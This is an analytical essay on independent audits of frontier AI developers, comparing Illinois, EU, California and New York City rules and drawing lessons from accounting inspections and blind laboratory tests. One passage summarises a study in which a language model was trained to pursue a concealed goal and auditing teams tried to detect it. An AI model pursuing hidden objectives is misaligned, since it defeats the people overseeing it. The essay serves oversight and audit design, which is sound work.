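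Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. A developer therefore can't legally block a report or cut a finding because it is unfavourable, a protection METR did not have at OpenAI. But trade secrets can cover a great deal, and officials who request the report also get a redacted copy, so they may struggle to check whether a redaction was justified.

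A developer that fails to have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. That amount is also about the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give for a moderately thorough audit (AAL-2), so skipping the first audit might cost no more than having one of that standard. Bad publicity would probably deter a large developer more than the fine.

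The Act doesn't penalize auditors for careless or dishonest work, and it doesn't require anyone to repeat a sample of that work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The legislature could have had the state's emergency management agency assign the auditors and collect their fees from developers, since Section 18 already makes each large developer pay the agency a share of the cost of administering the law.

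### How the pathogen audit would turn out in Illinois

The Act does not forbid a company from using a rubric that denies credit for one missing temperature. If the pathogen developer's framework tied its threshold to the company's own rubric of this kind, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed its framework by adding no safeguards at 46 per cent.

If the auditor suspected that 46 per cent was too low, the ban on misleading statements might allow it to have experts re-grade the 400 responses to find out whether the company's public claim was false. It could argue that the responses were "reasonably necessary" materials. But the Act doesn't require this, and the developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor that wants to be rehired has little reason to volunteer for the extra work.

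### California, New York and the White House Accord

Illinois's audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that fact.

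Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois as part of a shift from developers' own disclosures to independent verification. One state is weak evidence of a trend, but the law may have effects outside Illinois because developers generally sell the same models nationwide and anyone can read a published audit.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a signatory that hired a friendly auditor, or none, would break only a public promise.

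### The EU's code for outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way to show compliance. Developers can decline to sign it, as Meta did, but must still comply with the Act.

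Signatories to the code agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test each model, in addition to testing it themselves. Illinois does not require auditors to test the model. The code allows two exceptions.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick tests, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code appeared, so it may never have had an outside evaluation. The exception should rarely help a developer whose new model is its most capable yet. But the developer runs the quick tests, so a low score can exempt the model from the outside evaluation that would have checked that score.

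The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify going without those evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. With only a few hundred specialists, some searches may fail despite a real effort, but a developer could also discourage applicants by offering a short deadline or poor terms.

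The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and free from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. This may be stricter than the Illinois rule. An auditor that owned no shares in a developer but earned a third of its income from it might satisfy the Illinois rule and still be financially dependent. The code doesn't say what percentage of income counts as dependence, and the European Commission was still working out the details in the summer of 2026. *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on the independence and qualifications that outside evaluators should have.

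Several other provisions deal with problems that evaluators have met in their contracts:

- Evaluators should get enough time, with at least 20 business days as a guide for most tests.
- They should get suitable access, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.
- The developer may not store or analyse their questions and the model's answers without their permission.
- The developer gives the AI Office any available reports by the evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings.

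After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the model and promise not to retaliate against good-faith testing. A signatory's disclosure procedure may not delay publication for more than 30 business days, unless the case is exceptional. These promises resemble the safe harbour that researchers have asked for.

The public may see much less than the AI Office does. Developers publish summaries of their risk reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office receives the full report, with at least five random samples of questions and answers from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to check the grading. If one grade in ten were wrong, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that all five sampled grades were right. But the AI Office can ask for more samples, and could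 then have its own experts grade them without seeing the developer's grades.

### When the European Commission picks the evaluator

The Commission can also choose the evaluator itself. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 92*, which has applied since 2 August 2026, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

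Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand whatever access suits the evaluation, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logging so the company can't see the test questions. It can also recruit experts through an open call or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* has 60 members. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members should be paid under the Commission's rules and be independent of every AI provider.

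When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Checking every provider can catch conflicts that Illinois law misses, such as an evaluator who works for the developer's main rival. The Commission also considers whether it has appointed the expert before, since an expert can come to depend on a public client too. A past contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which makes sense when so few people can do the work. Developers can object to an expert if they give reasons, but they can't choose a replacement.

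This arrangement removes the developer's control over selection and payment, as random assignment and central funding did in Gujarat. However, the Commission can use it only to investigate particular cases, so it doesn't produce an audit every year. These experts may never examine a developer that files a plausible report and attracts no suspicion. Political considerations could also make the Commission hesitate to use the power, which would leave the developer's chosen evaluator as the only outside check.

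### What the EU learned from auditing platforms

The EU has more detailed rules for auditors of online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, services such as social networks, shops and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Article 37 of that law, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars an auditor that has sold the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit. The auditor must also promise not to sell them for 12 months afterwards. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) counts even a one-off test of content moderation for a platform's internal use as a non-audit service.

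A similar rule for AI would stop an organisation from helping a developer test its safeguards and then auditing those safeguards a few months later. This would prevent auditors from judging their own work, but it might also rule out most of the groups that know a developer's models best, since many of them have done outside testing for the same few companies.

Platforms may not influence the auditor's choice of methods, tests or conclusions. The auditor must design its methods before the audit begins and report any later changes. The audit report must include the contract between them as an annex. If AI auditors had to annex their contracts, readers would no longer depend on an organisation such as METR to disclose its terms voluntarily.

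The rules give platforms much more influence over the criteria. Before any audit work starts, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, along with its present and past measurements. The auditor then bases its criteria on those benchmarks. According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, the final version of the rules removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria. If an auditor considers a platform compliant by the platform's benchmarks but has remarks about them, it gives a "positive with comments" conclusion. Deloitte, which audits companies, notes that audit providers had recommended changes to the draft, so platforms weren't alone in lobbying on it.

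Under this approach, an auditor of the pathogen test would read the rubric and the 46 per cent score first, grade by that rubric, and return a positive conclusion with a comment that the rubric seems strict. The platform rules are sometimes less deferential and require an auditor to judge for itself whether a platform has assessed its risks appropriately and whether its measures against them work.

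Auditors still found fault with the platforms that chose and paid them. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that 19 services were audited in 2024 and all but one of the reports included negative conclusions. This is some evidence against the view that paid auditors always please their clients. But each report covers many separate obligations, and failing one is enough for a negative conclusion. If a platform had an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each of 50 obligations, 92 per cent of reports would contain at least one negative conclusion. The count doesn't show whether auditors were tough on the failures that mattered most.

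The Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021) recommended rotating auditors, separating auditing from consulting, and paying auditors from an industry-wide fund. The final law contains versions of the first two, but platforms still pay their own auditors.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law requires an employer that uses software to score or screen job candidates to have an independent auditor test it for bias at least once a year, and to publish a summary of the results. The employer or vendor chooses the auditor, but the city's rules bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the software, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a significant financial interest in either.

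The city fixed the main calculation, which leaves less room to argue about criteria. For software that selects candidates, the auditor works out an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. This law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

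*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or under 5 per cent, and the required notices to candidates from 13. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

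Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. Employers that commission audits may tend to use fairer software, or those with poor results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. In the second case, the published audits would make hiring software look fairer than it is, just as blocked reports would make AI models look safer than they are.

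In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city agency relied mainly on complaints, but three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls about the law to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

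The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could cost an employer about $546,000. The fines were not obviously too small, but employers had little reason to worry about them because the city rarely looked for violations.

Illinois should find it easier to tell who has to comply, because computing power and revenue are harder to dispute than whether software "substantially assists" a decision. The state will also publish a list of large developers that have filed the required disclosures. With perhaps a dozen companies to watch, officials would notice a missing audit, though a weak one would be much harder to spot.

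### The rules compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice | AI Act, Article 92 | Digital Services Act | NYC Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | Developer | Developer | European Commission | Platform | Employer or software vendor |
| Who pays | Developer | Not specified | European Commission | Platform | Not specified; usually employer or vendor |
| Barred ties | Financial interest in either direction; fee that depends on the result | Financial, operational or management dependence | Experts must be independent of providers; Commission weighs recent contracts and other ties | Related non-audit work within 12 months before or after; fee that depends on the result | Role in the software; job with, or significant financial interest in, employer or vendor |
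| Limit on repeat audits | None | None | None, but earlier appointments count | Ten years in a row | None |
| Publication | Redacted report within 30 days | Reports to the AI Office; public summary where necessary | No duty in Article 92 | Report, with confidential material removed | Summary of results |
| Maximum sanction | $1 million, then $3 million | None of its own; AI Act fines for breaking the Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 6% of turnover | $500, then $1,500, counted daily |
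| What graders may see | No rule | Blinding is an optional example | No rule | No rule; auditor receives past measurements first | No rule; the audit is mostly calculation |

### What a blinding rule could require

None of these laws requires graders to judge a response before they see the developer's grade. The EU code comes closest, since it requires rigorous evaluations and its glossary suggests that developers can avoid bias in human labelling "through blinding or reporting inter-annotator agreement".

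Agreement can rise because graders have all seen the same earlier label, as it did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Because the code says "or", a developer could skip blinding, report the higher agreement that resulted, and cite the code's example in support. Changing "or" to "and" would fix this.

The code also has developers give evaluators test sets and past results, as appropriate, but doesn't specify when. An auditor under the code or the platform rules can still withhold those documents from its graders, and a blinding rule would require it to. For audits graded by people or AI models, the rule could require staged unblinding, a statement in the report of what the graders could see and when, and reasons for any departure from the procedure. It should also preserve the auditor's access to documents, so that developers can't use blinding as an excuse to withhold their own grades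 from the auditor.

American drug regulation offers a precedent for a looser rule. Clinical studies that support a new drug must take adequate measures to minimise bias among patients, observers and analysts, and their reports must describe those measures. Blinding is given as an example in the federal rules, but other methods are allowed. The Illinois legislature could similarly expand the list of what an auditor's report must contain to include the measures taken to minimise bias among graders.

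A blinding rule would add little work to an Illinois audit, because the auditor will mostly read policies and interview staff, and may not grade any responses. One could object that the rule would therefore rarely apply, but it would apply when a score is used to decide whether a model is dangerous.

More seriously, a badly written rule could make audits worse, as Ofqual's results for lone blind markers suggest. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by regulating the order in which graders see information and letting them revise their grades afterwards. They would also need to avoid making one blind grade final.

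The extra work would be noticeable but not prohibitive. In the earlier illustration, a blind grader disagreed with the developer on 88 of 400 responses. If three graders each reconsidered 88 responses at eight minutes per response, this would add about 35 hours to the 160 that the first round took. The auditor would also need a custodian.

Lawmakers would also lack direct evidence from AI audits. Statutes are slow to change, and the best procedure for AI graders may be different in two years. These are good reasons to put only a duty to disclose in law and leave the detailed procedure to a standard that experts can revise. Disclosure would also start to produce the missing evidence, since readers could compare audits whose graders had seen the developer's grades with those whose graders had not.

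Officials can't tell from a finished report whether a grader looked at the developer's spreadsheet. With time-stamped grades, they could check whether the auditor locked its grades before the custodian released the developer's, but not whether a colleague had told a grader about the 46 per cent score. To catch that, officials would have to interview graders or plant errors of their own. New York City's experience suggests that an agency without staff for such checks won't find many violations.

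## How auditors are registered, accredited and inspected

Requiring graders to lock their grades before seeing the developer's achieves little if nobody checks that they did. An authority can check auditors through registration, accreditation and inspection. Registration puts an auditor on an official list. Accreditation is an authorised body's formal recognition that an auditor is competent and impartial, given after the body has examined the auditor's staff and methods. Inspection is a review of an auditor's completed audits.

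| | What the authority looks at | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Names, contact details, declared methods | Firms that nobody can trace, or that the authority has already struck off | Incompetence, bias and careless grading |
| Accreditation | Staff, methods and conflict-of-interest rules, usually with a visit | An auditor with no biologists or no grading procedure | Slanted or careless work after the visit |
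| Inspection | Records of finished audits | Missing evidence, or grades that moved once the developer's were visible | Faults that left no record, and audits the inspector didn't pick |

### California's registry

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither makes a developer hire one.

The first, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a registry by 1 January 2029, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a review of whether the pathogen developer had followed its framework would probably count. A study that only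 measured what the developer's model could do might not count.

To register, an auditor submits its business details, any accreditations it holds, the California laws it audits against, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name any standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes this information, though the auditor can redact trade secrets from the procedure. The law does not require the agency to test the auditor's competence, and the registry must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement. The agency can make registration more demanding by adding professional standards through regulation.

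The independence rules go further than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed or ran for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
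- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.

An earlier version would have barred the auditor from working for the developer for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor's employee can seek a job with the developer the day after signing the report. Like the Illinois law, the rules also don't address the auditor's hope of being hired for future audits.

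The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. In the pathogen audit, the auditor might have to state that it saw only 400 stored responses. But the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the audited company, which already knows about that limit.

A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general. The agency must first give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. It investigates reports of misconduct, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. A developer has no reason to report a lenient auditor, and outsiders may never see the audit report, so complaints would mostly have to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. New York City relied on complaints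 to enforce its hiring law and found very few violations. California does require auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so inspectors could review past audits if a later law added inspections.

Licensed accountants must also register, but they can meet the law's requirements on independence and reports by following their profession's own rules. Complaints against them that the agency upholds go to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. CalMatters lists that board among the bill's opponents, along with the California Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance and three other technology trade associations. The supporters include Anthropic, the audit firm A-LIGN, Common Sense Media and Oakland Privacy.

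### California's voluntary designation

The second law, SB 813, comes closer to accreditation by letting the agency designate an auditor as an "independent verification organisation" if it has shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing methods to assess them. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The agency then has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it.

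The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a designated organisation to accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must consider whether the organisation is free of "operational or management dependence" on that company. The EU's code for outside evaluators uses nearly the same phrase but adds financial dependence. California's test is instead whether financial relationships affect the organisation's judgement, which is much harder to establish than the share of its income that comes from one client.

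Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, material misrepresentations, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. An auditor that began earning most of its income from one developer might have to disclose this in its annual report.

Developers don't have to use these organisations, though earlier versions of the bill gave them a stronger reason to do so. The April 2025 version offered civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), created a presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Either version would have made a lenient certifier very valuable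 to developers. Under the final law, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but is not conclusive.

The legislature also dropped a plan for a seven-member commission. The commission would have written two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and another for systems that went well beyond it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final text doesn't mention the commission, although Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that the law creates it. The law keeps the designation, the suspension procedures, the conflict-of-interest criteria and the working groups, which must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

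The loss of the commission matters because no other body was assigned to write the standards. The agency identifies and considers existing standards, and each applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it wants to use. How much designation means will depend on how closely the agency examines those proposals.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported California's two laws, though CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement and sees the laws as a step in the right direction. Both companies also supported the Illinois law, which, unlike California's, imposes obligations on them. A policy analyst told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", but the start may be slower. Illinois doesn't require developers to begin hiring auditors until 2028, and California's registry doesn't have to open until a year later. Audits of compliance with the Illinois law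 probably don't fall under the registry.

### The standards that accreditors would use

Accreditation bodies in other fields judge organisations against international standards. Four of them could apply to AI auditors.

| Standard | Written for | Most useful rule for an AI audit | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Validate the method and evaluate the uncertainty of its results | Assumes a settled method |
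| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Grades of independence | Gives no test of whether an expert's judgement about a model is sound |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products | Someone who took no part in the evaluation makes the decision | Needs agreed requirements for the product |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Auditors need specific knowledge of AI | Covers the company's procedures, not what a model can do |

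ISO/IEC 17025 is the natural standard for accrediting an auditor that scores written responses. An accredited laboratory has to show that its method measures what it should, and its report must state that the results relate only to the items it tested. A reader would then know that a score applies only to the version of the model that was tested, which may not be the one on sale. But if a client asks for a method that the laboratory considers inappropriate, the standard only requires the laboratory to tell the client. The pathogen developer could insist on its strict rubric despite the laboratory's objection and still get a score from an accredited laboratory.

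Validating the test methods is a harder problem. A chemist can validate a test for lead by adding a known amount of lead to water and checking the result. An AI auditor can check its own grading against known answers, but nobody knows how much dangerous information a new model can provide, so the auditor can't easily check whether better prompts would have drawn out more. Red teamers also invent methods as they work, which is hard to reconcile with accreditation because a certificate usually lists the methods the accreditor has approved.

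The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 allows more room for professional judgement. It defines three types of inspection body. Type A is independent of the parties involved and doesn't design, make or supply the things it inspects. Type B is a separate unit that inspects only for its parent organisation, as a developer's internal test team might. Type C belongs to an organisation that also designs or supplies the kinds of things it inspects, and may inspect for outsiders if it keeps the two roles apart. These labels would help readers of system cards, where "external" can mean several things. A Type A body can still depend on one client's fees, because the types are based on what a body does and who owns it.

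ISO/IEC 17065 would suit a scheme that certifies models as safe. Such a scheme would need a document setting out what a safe model must do, in enough detail for two certifiers to reach the same decision. No such document exists for frontier models. It would also be unclear whether a certificate still applied after each update to a model.

ISO/IEC 42006 governs the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had such a certificate. A certifier of this kind could confirm that the pathogen developer had a written grading procedure, trained its graders and kept records, without judging whether the 46 per cent figure was right. An Illinois compliance audit involves similar checks, so the standard suits that audit better than a test of capabilities.

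None of the four standards requires graders to work without seeing the client's answers. All four also treat the client's information as confidential by default, but the main intended reader of a frontier safety evaluation is the public. An accreditor could combine the testing rules of 17025 with Type A independence, but would have to add its own requirements on blinding, access and publication.

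### Testing auditors with disguised samples

Many accredited laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an outside body sends samples with known contents and compares the results. The staff usually know they are being tested, but in a blind test the samples look like ordinary work.

Laboratories can perform much worse on disguised test samples than on samples they know to be tests. In 1985 Hansen, Caudill and Boone reported how 13 laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics had performed on disguised samples. Error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from zero to 100 per cent. They concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that a laboratory can run blind tests routinely. Between 2015 and 2018 its quality staff added 973 disguised samples to the casework, and analysts spotted only 51 of them.

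An accreditor could do the same to an AI auditor. Suppose it mixes 60 responses to pathogen questions, for which a panel of experts has settled the correct grades, into the 400 that the auditor receives. It attaches to each of the 60 an invented grade, presented as the developer's, which is wrong for 20 and right for 40. These seeded errors, which measure deference within one audit, would also let an outsider compare auditors. The table uses the earlier illustration, in which a grader is right 85 per cent of the time without help, and adds a grader who always contradicts the developer.

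| Grader | Wrong grades caught, of 20 | Right grades overturned, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every response herself | 17 | 6 |
| Defers to the developer on 60% | 7 | 2 |
| Always disagrees with the developer | 20 | 40 |

The accreditor needs both columns, because otherwise the third grader would rank first. With a pass mark of 12 out of 20 planted errors, the first grader would fail about once in 750 tests and the second would pass about once in 65. With only 10 planted errors and a pass mark of six, the second would pass about once in 12. Even with 20 errors, a mediocre grader who caught 70 per cent on average would pass nearly nine tests out of ten, so the method is better at identifying bad auditors than at ranking decent ones.

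Grading the extra 60 responses would take 24 hours, with three graders spending eight minutes each per response, in addition to the 160 hours for the real ones. An auditor that hides the developer's grades at first should pass the first stage easily. The accreditor should therefore also check the grades after unblinding and the auditor's report, since an auditor can catch an error and not report it.

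Disguising test samples would be harder than in Houston, because a crime laboratory handles thousands of cases, while an AI auditor may have only a handful of clients and know them all. Auditors would probably recognize an invented commission. Mixing samples into a real audit would require the developer's help, and a developer that wanted a favorable result could warn the auditor. The accreditor could reduce that risk by collecting the real responses from the developer, mixing in the samples and sending the set to the auditor itself. The accreditor would also need new samples each time, from the small group of experts with permission to read such material.

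Testing whether auditors can find a hidden problem requires building a model that has one, as well as grading their work. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a study from Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. The test was open, meaning the teams knew it was an exercise, so the results may overstate their ability. An accreditor could still use the same design, and might also learn that an auditor had failed because it was given too little access.

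### What inspectors found in company audits

American accounting has the longest record of inspecting auditors. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can punish them. Every year it inspects the firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years.

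Its inspectors read the working papers of selected audits. In about 40 per cent of the audits reviewed in the 2022 inspections, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure rose to 46 per cent in 2023 and fell to 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors concentrate on audits they consider risky, so these rates don't represent all audits, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But every one of these firms was registered and its accountants held licences, and neither safeguard ensured that they gathered enough evidence.

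It is harder to show that inspection improves audits. Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that admitted American inspectors and others in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Gujarat's experiment, but it supports the same conclusion.

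Inspectors can also be compromised. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using leaked lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff had re-reviewed the papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. Some of the information came from a board employee who was looking for a job at KPMG. Keeping such lists secret blinds firms to which audits will be inspected, and a field as small as AI evaluation would have at least as much trouble doing so.

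The board's timetable wouldn't suit AI. AI auditors would have only a few clients each, so they would all fall in the group inspected every three years. An inspector might not read a lenient report from 2028 until 2031, when the model would be long obsolete. But there will be so few audits of frontier developers that an inspector could read every one within months. The inspector could start with the time-stamped grades.

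### A certifier that never looked at the product

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French company that made breast implants. European rules required it to have a private certifier approve its quality system, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German firm officially authorized to do this. PIP then filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then around 300,000 women had PIP implants.

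TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records, which might have shown how little approved gel PIP was buying, and never had an implant tested. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine business records or test devices, although they had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not comply. French courts later reached conflicting decisions on whether TÜV Rheinland was liable.

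PIP deceived its certifier, but nobody has shown that an AI developer has done the same. The certifier checked PIP's paperwork but not its product, a method that would also miss deception by an AI developer. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and Illinois audits in which nobody runs the model have the same weakness. The EU now requires medical device certifiers to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

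An AI auditor can do part of this cheaply. After a model's release, the auditor can open ordinary customer accounts, repeat some of its test questions and compare the answers with those it got before. A large difference would suggest that the developer had supplied a different version for the audit, or had since changed the model or its safeguards. This check wouldn't reveal a version that the developer uses only internally.

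### The complaint that there are no standards

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected that the Illinois law requires audits for which no recognised standards or certified auditors exist. Four business groups made the same point about California's registry in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said that auditors need certification, professional oversight and clear standards.

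They are right about much of this. There is no accepted standard for how strict a pathogen rubric should be, or for how many hours of failed attempts show that a model lacks a skill. Two competent auditors could disagree, and a company facing a fine deserves to know what it will be judged against. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who welcomed the California laws, told CIO Dive that audits work best against a defined set of expectations.

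The objection is weaker as a reason to wait. The business groups opposed California's registry, although it was meant to supply some of the professional oversight they said was missing. The Business Software Alliance first argued that AI auditing lacked standards and a framework for auditors' conduct, and later that creating a general framework would be premature. Both claims can be true, but together they leave no obvious time to start. The California Chamber of Commerce made the more practical suggestion of leaving standards to established bodies that bring together thousands of experts, though it acknowledged that this takes many years.

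In its analysis of AB 1405, a committee replied that developers' tests of their own systems follow no binding standard either. It added that New York City's hiring law had already created a market for AI auditors. That market shows that firms appear when a law creates demand, but it is weak evidence that they can do this work, since New York auditors mostly calculate selection rates.

Much of what an auditor needs isn't specific to AI. Other professions wrote rules decades ago for disclosing funding, locking grades, keeping records and submitting to blind tests, and an AI auditor can follow them. For the AI-specific parts, it can use the government institutes' testing guidance, the STREAM reporting criteria and AEF-1, which sets out the evaluators' own minimum terms. A law could require auditors to follow these rules and standards now, and set the pass marks for dangerous capabilities once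 experts agree on them.

### Whom accreditation might shut out

Requirements that keep out bad auditors also keep out small ones. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the post-Enron reforms, and that these firms had done lower-quality work on average than those that stayed. The losses may therefore have been worth it in accounting, but similar requirements in AI could exclude some of the field's most expert auditors, as strict fee limits could.

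Fees could add to it. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to CalMatters. If 100 auditors shared that equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000, or between a sixth and a third of the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues give for an audit. The law caps fees at the cost of running the scheme but lets the agency charge less, and the state could pay the difference.

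Critics also worry because California's ban on unregistered audits isn't limited to audits that a developer has commissioned. If a campaign group investigated whether a company had followed its published framework, it would be assessing processes that state law requires, and the company's lawyers might call that an unregistered audit. The legislature probably didn't intend this, since the law defines an AI auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party. The agency could exclude unpaid public-interest research by regulation, and it would be wise to do so before 2029.

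Accreditation can also change how auditors spend their time. An assessor can easily check that an auditor has a conflict-of-interest policy, but judging whether its red teamers are imaginative is much harder, so auditors will concentrate on what assessors check. Accreditation based on blind tests would at least reward auditors for finding errors, though they could train their staff for the kinds of error that usually appear in the tests.

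### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a body to oversee the organisations that do the audits. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, is the most developed plan in American legislation. As the Assembly committee describes it, a federal centre would license verification organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules, review the results of their audits, and suspend or revoke licences. Large developers would have to retain a licensed organisation and undergo verification twice a year. California's agency has a version of some of these powers but is not required to read any audits.

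Auditors could instead review one another, which would be quicker to arrange and would use people who understand the work. American accounting firms did this before 2002. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen and gave it a clean report around the time Andersen's client Enron was collapsing. Each firm knew that it would be reviewed in turn, which gave it a reason to be lenient. This problem could be worse in AI, which has far fewer auditors than accounting had.

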